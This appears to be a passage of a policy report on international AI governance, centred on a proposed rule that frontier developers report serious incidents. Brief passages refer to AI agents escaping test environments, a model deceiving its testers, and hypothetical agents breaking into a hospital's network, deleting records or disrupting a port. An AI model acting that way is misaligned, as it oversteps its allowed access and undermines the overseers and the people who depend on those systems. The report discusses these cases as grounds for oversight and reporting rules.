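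The mapping covers twenty jurisdictions chosen for variety, so "22%" is not an estimate for the world. Its categories are based partly on EU law, which helps the EU score well. It also leaves out the United States and China, and does not count duties to report near misses. Above all, it records what texts require, not what people do. A Japanese expert told the authors that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so Japan may get more compliance from its 25 non-binding provisions than some countries get from statutes.

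The analyst Anton Leicht thinks middle powers should focus on how AI is used, as most of their rules already do. But that focus will not get the companies that train frontier models to submit reports.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. The parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. They must also assess and reduce risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

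The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures", so a government can require little of its developers. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research before release. Schwab and colleagues excluded the treaty from their count because it addresses AI systems in general and contains nothing specific to the capabilities of general-purpose models.

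The treaty must be ratified by five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If the fifth ratification came on 10 February 2027, for example, the treaty would apply from 1 June. Only five ratifications are needed, yet none of the signatories ratified in the first year. Signing commits a government to little, as shown by the United States and the United Kingdom, which were among the first to sign.

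Take-up outside Europe is uneven. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the treaty. Five were Latin American, and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final. The EU had a strong presence in the talks. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) examines its efforts to shape the treaty and warns that exporting the AI Act could reduce the global reach of EU policy.

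The convention could provide a legal basis for the sample rule, but it does not require anyone to report an incident to an authority. Once the parties begin to meet, a coalition could ask them to recommend such a duty. It would get a more useful result sooner by amending a law that already requires reporting.

### Extending a rule that already exists

Some frontier developers already have to report serious incidents to a public authority, and California's law adds a fixed deadline. A coalition can therefore build on an existing rule, but it has to widen what counts as an incident and get the reports to more governments.

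The EU's Code is the best place to widen the definition. It is due for review every two years, so the next review will probably be in mid-2027, and its signatories already meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. A coalition could ask for the definition to include near misses and incidents during testing before release. The Code requires developers to report near misses only in limited circumstances, and lets them judge whether a near miss matters. Because signing is voluntary, developers can refuse an addition they dislike, but a signatory that left over a requirement to report escaped agents would attract scrutiny from the AI Office, which can fine it. If the Act turns out not to cover testing, a revised Code could only request reports from testing, and the EU would have to amend the Act to require them.

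Korea may offer an earlier opening. In summer 2026 its government was consulting on a draft notice for operators of high-performance AI that might add some of the reporting duties its AI law lacks. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have AI bills before their legislatures, although Chilean experts expect Chile's bill to go no further in its present form.

These governments could require developers to send them copies of reports already filed elsewhere. Divisibility limits the Brussels effect because a developer can easily keep a report from other countries, but sending them a copy is just as easy. Kenya's parliament, for instance, could add a clause to its bill requiring any developer whose model is available in Kenya to send the country a copy of each incident report it files with the EU or California, on the same day. The developer would have no new form to fill in or definition to interpret,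 so it could hardly withdraw from the market over the cost. It would have a stronger objection on grounds of secrecy, because a report may describe a weakness that attackers could use. Kenya would need a small office that can store the reports securely and staff who can act on them, and a coalition could pay for both.

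## Can summits, company pledges and shared testing set the norm in practice?

Laws like the one before Kenya's parliament take years to pass, and most countries have not started on one. A company can make a promise much faster, and the promise can cover every country where its models are available. Since 2023, governments have collected such promises at AI summits and through the G7, and a network of government institutes has begun to test models together.

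In *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided*, Cyrus Hodes asks whether this activity is building anything durable. Hodes founded AI Safety Connect, which brings together officials, developers and civil society. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that the most realistic path is "convergence through practice". Companies' voluntary commitments develop into shared assessments and similar standards. Eventually, market expectations of compliance become strong enough to work like regulation, and legislators could then write them into law without requiring much more of anyone. The sample rule would follow this path if developers promised to report incidents, agreed on a common form, and then found that customers avoided any company that refused to use it.

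### From Bletchley to Geneva

Britain held the first AI summit, on the safety of frontier models, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it a major diplomatic achievement because China, Brazil, India and Indonesia signed a general declaration about risks alongside the United States and the EU. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, backed a plan to test models before release. Carnegie mistakenly describes the declaration China signed as a commitment on such testing.

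| Summit | Main text | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
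| Delhi, February 2026 | Delhi Declaration | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Not yet agreed | |

The summits have grown as their subject has widened. Delegates from over 100 countries and more than 20 heads of state attended the Delhi summit, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The organisers set up seven working groups, on subjects from human capital to economic development. Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* points out that safety, the sole focus of the first two summits, had become one topic among many. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* considers it noteworthy that the United States signed the Delhi text after refusing to sign in Paris. The United States probably found the Delhi text easier to sign because doing so meant agreeing to less.

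Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes a clear shift at the Paris and Delhi summits from safety towards innovation and national AI champions. Safety researchers now often meet at events outside the official programme. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* had already suggested that the summits might no longer play the role envisaged at Bletchley, and that a narrower effort on security risks could be more practical.

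Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the UN's second Dialogue. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists its priorities as the opportunities of AI and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who used to run CERN, in charge of preparations. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

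### Who kept the Seoul pledge?

The Seoul commitments are the most specific promise from the summits. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would look for severe risks in its models and the threshold at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. The signatories came from North America, Europe, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most important Chinese developers, did not sign.

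By METR's count in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, so compliance was good among the largest American developers. None of the three Chinese signatories was on METR's list.

A published framework is weak evidence of what a company does. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only some weeks later, when people were already using the model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had disclosed about a similar set of promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. A company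 may guard its weights well without disclosing how, but governments and customers can't rely on a promise they can't check.

Companies can also weaken their own frameworks. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since a developer that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. But it makes the pledge weakest when competition is most intense, which casts doubt on the idea that commitments naturally harden.

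### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 has its own voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023. Its code of conduct asks developers of advanced AI to work towards reporting incidents, among other things. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for companies to explain how they apply the code.

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names thirteen companies that committed to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Seven are Japanese, among them Fujitsu, NTT and Rakuten. A government that sponsors a voluntary scheme can evidently recruit its own companies, though most of the Japanese ones are not frontier developers. By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

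Later that month the OECD (2026) launched a shorter version of the form, mainly to attract small and medium-sized firms. This will probably lead to more reports, but few from frontier developers, which could already afford the staff to complete the longer form. The next review will cover reports submitted by 1 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

The reports describe a company's practices, so a developer can set out an excellent procedure for handling incidents without disclosing a recent one. The OECD also warns participants that reporting "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", so the European Commission would have to decide to accept the reports before companies could use them to meet the EU's transparency duties, as suggested earlier.

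Political support is also weak. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts in June 2026 did not mention the process, although the OECD had updated its framework only weeks before.

### Testing models together

Whether countries converge on a norm through practice also depends on shared assessment. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has run three joint exercises.

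In the pilot, members tested one of Meta's Llama models on two evaluation platforms and compared how their methods affected the results, as Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes. The next exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English, so citizens of members like Kenya may get less protection from the same model. The third exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

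Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says these exercises are meant to refine best practice for testing. Most of the results are therefore lessons about how to test models, and the network has not used them to declare any model safe or unsafe.

A hypothetical example shows why the testing method matters. Suppose a model can break into a test server on one attempt in five. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. An institute that allows ten attempts and counts a success if any of them works will report about 89%, because the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each institute's country restricted models with reported success rates above 50%, the second country would restrict this model and the first would allow it.

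The network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, completed its first guidance on such questions in July 2026, twenty months after its founding. It wrote the guidance for independent evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to choose a benchmark, which settings and scoring rules to record, and how to get a model's best performance. The members plan to focus on agents next.

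The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where Britain also became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the new name as a way to help the science of measurement keep pace with the technology. Politics probably played a part too. Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names earlier that year, and a more neutral name for the network presumably made it easier for the American institute to stay. The United States is still a member, although the published lists of participants in the language and agent exercises do not include it.

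Few of the members can compel a developer to do anything. Of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. In Britain, Japan and Canada, the government does the testing and developers take part voluntarily, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to the bodies' mandates rather than their technical ability.

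### Do pledges turn into rules?

Market expectations are harder to find than pledges or tests. Schwab and colleagues cite Hodes's view that several large economies could influence developers anywhere by asking for the same things when they buy AI. Japan took a step in this direction in June 2026 with a guideline on government purchases of generative AI, which sets out the evidence suppliers must provide, regardless of where their models were built. If several governments asked for tests that followed the network's guidance, developers would have a commercial reason to run them.

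Public disapproval has limited effect without a law or a large buyer behind it. In December 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, some of them of children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) recounts that Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the offices of the social network X. xAI then blocked the images where they were illegal. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but the episode did not clearly break them because they concern severe risks of a different kind. It does suggest that a company under worldwide criticism may still do only what each country's law requires.

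Safety frameworks have nevertheless entered law without the steps that were supposed to prepare for this. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, very close to what companies promised in Seoul, and the EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to write one. Both were in force before the network of institutes had finished its first guidance.

| Step | Publishing a safety framework | Reporting incidents |
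|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 |
| Shared method | None; each company sets its own thresholds | OECD framework with 29 criteria, 2025 |
| Market expectation | Little sign of one | Little sign of one |
| Law | EU and California | EU and California, with different definitions |

California might have passed the law even without the pledge. But the leading developers had already written their frameworks, so they could hardly argue that the duty was impossible to meet. A pledge therefore seems most useful as preparation for a law, where a legislature is willing to pass one. Elsewhere, there is little evidence yet that practice alone will lead to firmer obligations.

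Skipping the middle steps causes problems. California and the EU both require incident reports, but they wrote their definitions before companies and governments had agreed on a common one. New York and California have since tried to limit these problems by coordinating on how to define AI incidents, according to participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues report.

### The companies' offer at Évian

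In June 2026, AI companies themselves asked for international standards. France had invited the heads of several of these companies to a working lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian. Five days before the lunch, the American government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models, and the company had shut them down worldwide. This gave the other governments at the lunch a new reason to worry about losing access to American AI.

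Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a forum to set global standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an American-led standards body that worked closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested cooperation, excluding China, on access to frontier models and trade in chips, according to a source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). All three companies would benefit from one set of rules instead of dozens.

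OpenAI's Chris Lehane, an interested party, told reporters that the countries and businesses in the room were "coalescing" around the idea. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the lunch produced no binding commitments. However, the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group records that the leaders agreed on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI.

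Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, thinks governments should accept the offer but change it. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he argues that governments and civil society must help to write the standards, and that compliance must not be optional. He cites two precedents from finance:

- The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering. A country that ignores them can end up on a blacklist, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with it.
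- The Basel Committee writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Wheeler dates the committee to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis, but central bankers founded it in 1974. The stricter rules known as Basel III are what followed the crisis.

The Basel arrangement would suit AI better than a blacklist. A blacklist puts pressure on a country that depends on foreign banks, but the leading AI developers are mostly American, and an American-led body would not blacklist the United States. Under the Basel approach, each government would apply the common standard to the companies within its reach. The AI Office could do so now. Most governments would first need to pass a law, as they did for banks long before Basel.

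Unlike the sample rule, Wheeler's proposed standards focus on how companies behave in the marketplace, including fair access to computing power and audits of their conduct, so a coalition would have to get safety incidents added. If the forum excluded China, it would have no obvious way to get reports from Chinese developers, even though companies in many countries use Chinese models.

Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the governments that founded that board already had national regulators with power over the banks.

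### What are the summits good for?

In *What AI Summits Are For*, Anton Leicht expects the summits to produce no international governance. He argues that AI now touches too many areas of politics for a single-issue meeting to cover, and that the United States and China will decide how to govern the technology itself and will resist others' attempts to do it for them.

He would use the summits to improve national strategies instead. He thinks many middle powers have barely begun to consider how AI will affect their economies and security. At a summit they can learn what developers expect to build, explain what they need and negotiate narrow deals. In his view, the resulting export and import agreements, industrial policy and plans for adopting AI would do more good than another declaration.

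The Delhi summit partly supports his view. According to Brookings, the American delegation announced both new ways to finance exports of American AI and a "Tech Corps" to help other countries deploy it. Governments could act on these announcements regardless of what was in the declaration.

The Seoul pledge is the best evidence on the other side, since a summit produced it and two jurisdictions had similar requirements in place within two years. Leicht could reply that one of those jurisdictions is California, where the developers are, so the case fits his view that America will govern the technology. He could add that the Seoul summit took place under a different American administration. Both points are fair reasons not to expect a treaty from Geneva, but a common incident form would need much less agreement.

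His advice can even support the sample rule. A government negotiating access to a frontier model could ask the developer to report to it any serious incidents that affect its citizens, as one term of the deal. That term would be part of a national strategy and also contractually binding. A summit is a convenient place to ask because ministers and company heads are in the same building.

### A common incident form by June 2027

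Other groups have already made proposals close to the sample rule. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) reports on a London meeting where 140 officials and experts discussed common reporting frameworks and secure ways to share what companies report. Just Security's article goes further, proposing that national AI institutes, including a Chinese counterpart, make binding commitments to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours when a harm crosses borders.

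Fast exchange between institutes would help less than it seems, because the institutes first need something to exchange. Suppose a model breaks into a Nairobi hospital's systems on 1 March and a patient is injured. The developer discovers this on 3 March, after the danger has passed, so California's 15-day deadline applies:

| | Report due in California | Kenya hears by |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange within 48 hours, current deadline | 18 March | 20 March |
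| Exchange within 48 hours, 72-hour deadline | 6 March | 8 March |

Even these dates are possible only if California's emergency office, which does not belong to the network, passes the report on immediately. Most of the delay comes from the developer's deadline, so a coalition should ask developers to pledge to report sooner.

The network of institutes could draft the form, since it has the technical staff and could start from the OECD's 29 criteria. It would have to decide which fields to publish and which to keep confidential. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute has suggested a similar division for test results. The Canadian institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold details that could help people misuse a model, such as ways around its safeguards. An incident form could likewise have a public summary and a confidential section for the authorities.

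Companies could then promise in Geneva to send the form to a public authority within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a serious incident. On the six-question test, the summit has a date, an agenda that includes safety and a good chance that the developers will attend. No government can veto a promise that a group of companies makes for itself, but the summit isn't connected to anything binding.

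The coalition can at least make broken promises easier to spot. Under the Hiroshima framework, each company could report once a year how many forms it had filed and at what level of severity. The authorities could compare this with the number they had received, and journalists could question a company that reported none after a widely publicised escape. A company could still hide an incident that nobody else had noticed, so the form should include the fields the AI Office and California need to accept it as a legal report. SC 42 could later adopt the same document as a publicly available specification, and a government that wanted a reporting law could refer to that specification instead of writing its own.

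Switzerland will presumably settle most of the summit's programme by the spring of 2027, so the institutes would need a draft within a few months. They could start by filling in a trial form for each of the July 2026 escapes and seeing where their answers differed.

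## What can the United States and China each bring about or block?

Nearly all the developers that would fill in such a form are American or Chinese, so it matters what their two governments want. Each government can stop some forums from adopting a rule and can also keep a rule that others have adopted from having effect, which takes different powers. Argentina could block a G20 statement on incident reporting, because the G20 works by consensus, but it has no frontier developer whose reports it could withhold. The United States has no vote on EU law and could not have stopped the AI Act, but it could threaten tariffs to press the EU to enforce the Act less strictly.

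### Voluntary access and a compulsory withdrawal

President Trump is reluctant to add guardrails to AI because he wants to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, fits that aim. It sets up a classified process for designating frontier models and a voluntary framework in which developers give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence.

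The order also leaves the purpose of this access unclear. Tanner and colleagues point out that it never directly mentions testing, and that officials' only stated task during the 30 days is to decide whether the model counts as a frontier model. The order does not connect the framework to the testing agreements that leading developers already have with a centre within NIST.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Such controls normally restrict what a company sends abroad, but Anthropic shut the models down worldwide, so Americans lost access too. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. As its title suggests,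 the voluntary framework now works much like a licensing system.

The episode shows that the American government can make a frontier developer obey an unwelcome order within days. A president who wanted incident reports could therefore probably get them without waiting for Congress. The same powers might also stop reports from leaving the country. Export controls can cover technical information as well as goods, so a developer might need a licence before telling the European Union exactly how its model broke into a network. There is no sign so far that the administration has tried this.

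Using these powers can worry America's partners. Participants told Tanner and colleagues that many partners now want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models. The government also depends on the companies it regulates. In February 2026 Anthropic refused Pentagon demands to remove safeguards from its models, and the government banned the company from federal work. Yet *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude model remained deeply embedded in targeting operations in Iran.

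A more regular system may follow. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA makes its members report certain events, such as serious rule violations, within 30 days. A similar body for AI could apply the sample rule to every American frontier developer at once. It has no founding date yet, but a coalition with American members should have a draft of the rule ready for whoever writes its rulebook.

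### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The United States is recruiting partners mainly through cooperation on supply chains. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Chile, Kazakhstan and the EU, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours a pro-growth approach to AI.

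Neither text covers the safety of frontier models in any detail. Pax Silica's first funded project is a digital platform to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs. The State Department expects to fund three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report, several participants questioned what the initiative has to offer, since it has no public framework or roadmap.

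Ariga thinks the partners could use Pax Silica to set their own conditions, including incident reporting, for access to joint projects. Ariga is writing about military AI, but the mechanism would also suit civilian models. It would tie the sample rule to a binding condition, which most forums lack. Whether Washington would accept such a condition depends on how badly it needs its partners' factories and minerals.

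### The G20 under an American presidency

The United States also holds the 2026 presidency of the G20, whose members include China, the EU, India and Brazil. Before technology ministers met in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official said that Washington would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). This is a way to block the adoption of rules very early, by preventing the creation of bodies that could propose them. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

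Ministers at the G20 Innovation Ministerial agreed on a joint statement and on the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which call for investment in basic research and faster commercial use, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). According to Nová's *USA tlačí na mírnější regulaci AI*, the principles call on governments to look first to existing laws and write new ones only where AI creates a truly new situation. The American announcement describes no means of enforcement.

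China joined the consensus on the Carolina Principles. *美國白宮科技政策辦公室（OSTP）與商務部主導提出的《新興技術卡羅萊納原則》* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese commentary, suggests that this was easy because the principles discourage new AI regulators, and China mostly regulates AI through existing agencies. Nine days later a Chinese state portal ran a commentary titled *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), or "The 'Carolina Principles' hide America's self-interested calculations", so China's support is presumably not very deep.

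The principles don't rule out incident reporting. Its supporters could argue that a group of agents breaking out of a test environment is the kind of new situation the principles allow for, or they could extend an existing law on cybersecurity incidents. But opponents can quote the principles too, and Stan expects national governments to treat G20 language as a reference point even though the G20 cannot compel anyone. The leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). A call for a new reporting duty has almost no chance there, because the United States holds the chair and any member can withhold consensus.

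### China's organisation and its rules at home

China presents itself as the defender of multilateral rules. At the North Carolina meeting, its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, backed the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards and called for a fair global framework with broad agreement, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). This position commits China to little, since the UN can impose little on developers, but it appeals to governments that feel left out of Western forums.

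China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a way for countries to build their own AI capabilities, and contrast it with an exclusive club.

| | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Partnership | World AI Cooperation Organization |
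|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | United States | United States | China |
| Signatories | 24 | 35 | 29 |
| Founding text | Non-binding declaration | Joint statement | Agreement to establish an organisation |
| Main offer | Secure supply chains | A pro-growth approach to AI | Help with developing AI at home |

The numbers are close, but they are weak evidence of what either side can deliver. Speakers in Tanner and colleagues' discussion noted that the Chinese organisation has no Western signatories and few African ones, which is a poor start for a body that promises to help developing countries. They saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments. If the organisation adopted the sample rule, nearly all the effect would depend on whether China applied the rule to its own developers, which it could do without any organisation.

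In some respects China already has stronger powers over developers than the United States formally claims. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if they offer the Chinese public generative AI that can influence public opinion. The assessment mostly covers forbidden content, but it gives officials an established way to hold back a model. Since November 2025, separate rules have required network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents, most of them within four hours. These rules would probably apply if a Chinese developer's agent damaged the company's own network, but not if a model merely deceived the people testing it.

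Extending the four-hour reporting rule to frontier AI incidents would be a fairly small step for Chinese regulators. Participants told Tanner and colleagues that Chinese AI law already contains the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk that the international safety reports use. The participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers will take catastrophic risk seriously before they see evidence of human-level AI. Foreign governments would gain little unless Chinese regulators shared the incident reports with them.

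### Do open models do more than diplomacy?

Some of the same participants suggested that China has done more to build up other countries' capabilities by releasing open models than through its diplomatic commitments. Developers of open models publish the weights, so a ministry in Nairobi can run one on its own machines and no foreign government can switch it off. That security must have looked more attractive after June, when Anthropic's customers lost two models without warning. Several firms are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable.

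This is the opinion of a few anonymous experts, and neither they nor Tanner and colleagues measured political support. Using a Chinese model doesn't commit a government to vote with China. The releases come from companies, which have begun to release models in stages and keep some closed for commercial reasons, so the Chinese state may not be able to rely on these releases indefinitely.

Open models create a problem for the sample rule whatever China intends. If a hospital runs a downloaded model on its own server and the model starts deleting records, the developer may never find out, so a duty on developers would produce no report. To cover such cases, the rule would also have to apply to large companies that host or operate frontier models. That would make it more like the laws on AI users that many middle powers already have.

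### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced new channels for dialogue between the two governments. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework, while the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the channels' promise as uncertain. They had reason to be careful, because around that time a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports.

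During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a direct channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

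Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation.

| Subject | Where it stands | What is missing |
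|---|---|---|
| Alerts about AI incidents | Agreed in September | A public definition of an incident, named staff and a procedure after an alert |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | A common method |
| Military decisions | Both leaders want humans involved | An explanation of how this would work |
| Advanced chips | Still in dispute | Any sign of agreement |

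EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) identified the gaps in the alert system shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Udinmwen makes a similar complaint about military AI in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Competition also continued during the week the leaders talked, when the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

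The incident channel is still the most useful of these subjects for the sample rule, because a government can pass on only what it knows. Suppose an American company's AI agent disrupts a port in Guangzhou. Order 14409 doesn't require the company to tell anyone. California's law may, but the company could take 15 days to report and would report to a state office. Federal officials could easily learn of the incident from their Chinese counterparts, which would be embarrassing, and possibly dangerous if Beijing had mistaken it for an attack. A national reporting duty would help the United States use a channel it asked for, and a coalition can make that case without mentioning global governance.

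The coalition could also offer both governments a definition, in the form of a severity scale from SC 42, where American and Chinese experts already work together. Both sides might accept it because neither would have to adopt the other's wording. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in Miami. A full standard will not exist by then, but their officials could take a one-page scale.

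### A treaty led by the two powers

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that such a system could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make one safe.

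The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. The limits would work as follows:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
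- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility.
- Members would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide.

Inspectors could check much of this because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies make them. The two powers would offer security guarantees and access to computing to attract other countries, and would sanction those that refused.

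Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. By their account, then, a lasting pause requires both countries and enforcement elsewhere. They concede that the political will did not exist when they wrote, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that it still doesn't.

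Their argument is strong for a halt, because one capable developer that carries on can defeat the purpose, but much weaker for incident reporting. Suppose five developers each have four serious incidents a year and only two of them report. Authorities learn of eight incidents out of twenty, which is a poor record but enough to warn some hospitals and spot a recurring fault. But if the same two developers stopped training while the other three carried on, one of those three would still build superintelligence.

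### Writing the rule first

Other states have good reasons not to wait for the United States and China to agree on a rule like this. Waiting would give each of the two countries a veto that it doesn't have under EU or Kenyan law, and would leave no draft ready for a crisis.

The record of such efforts on military AI is discouraging. Since 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea have led a series of summits on its responsible use. More than 60 countries endorsed the results of the first two, but in 2026 only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the declaration. The United States and China did not sign. Ariga attributes the reluctance partly to fear of falling behind rivals and partly to uncertainty about future relations with the two powers. A powerful state can evidently weaken a norm by staying out. But reporting an incident gives up less military advantage than limiting the use of a weapon,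 so more states might keep supporting the sample rule.

Countries that agree on a rule first can make it easy for the United States and China to join later. Suppose the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya agree on a 72-hour reporting rule. They could let any country join on the same terms, accept copies of reports that developers have filed in their home countries, and require no access to model weights. The United States could then take part through its own regulator without accepting a new global body, and China could take part without admitting inspectors.

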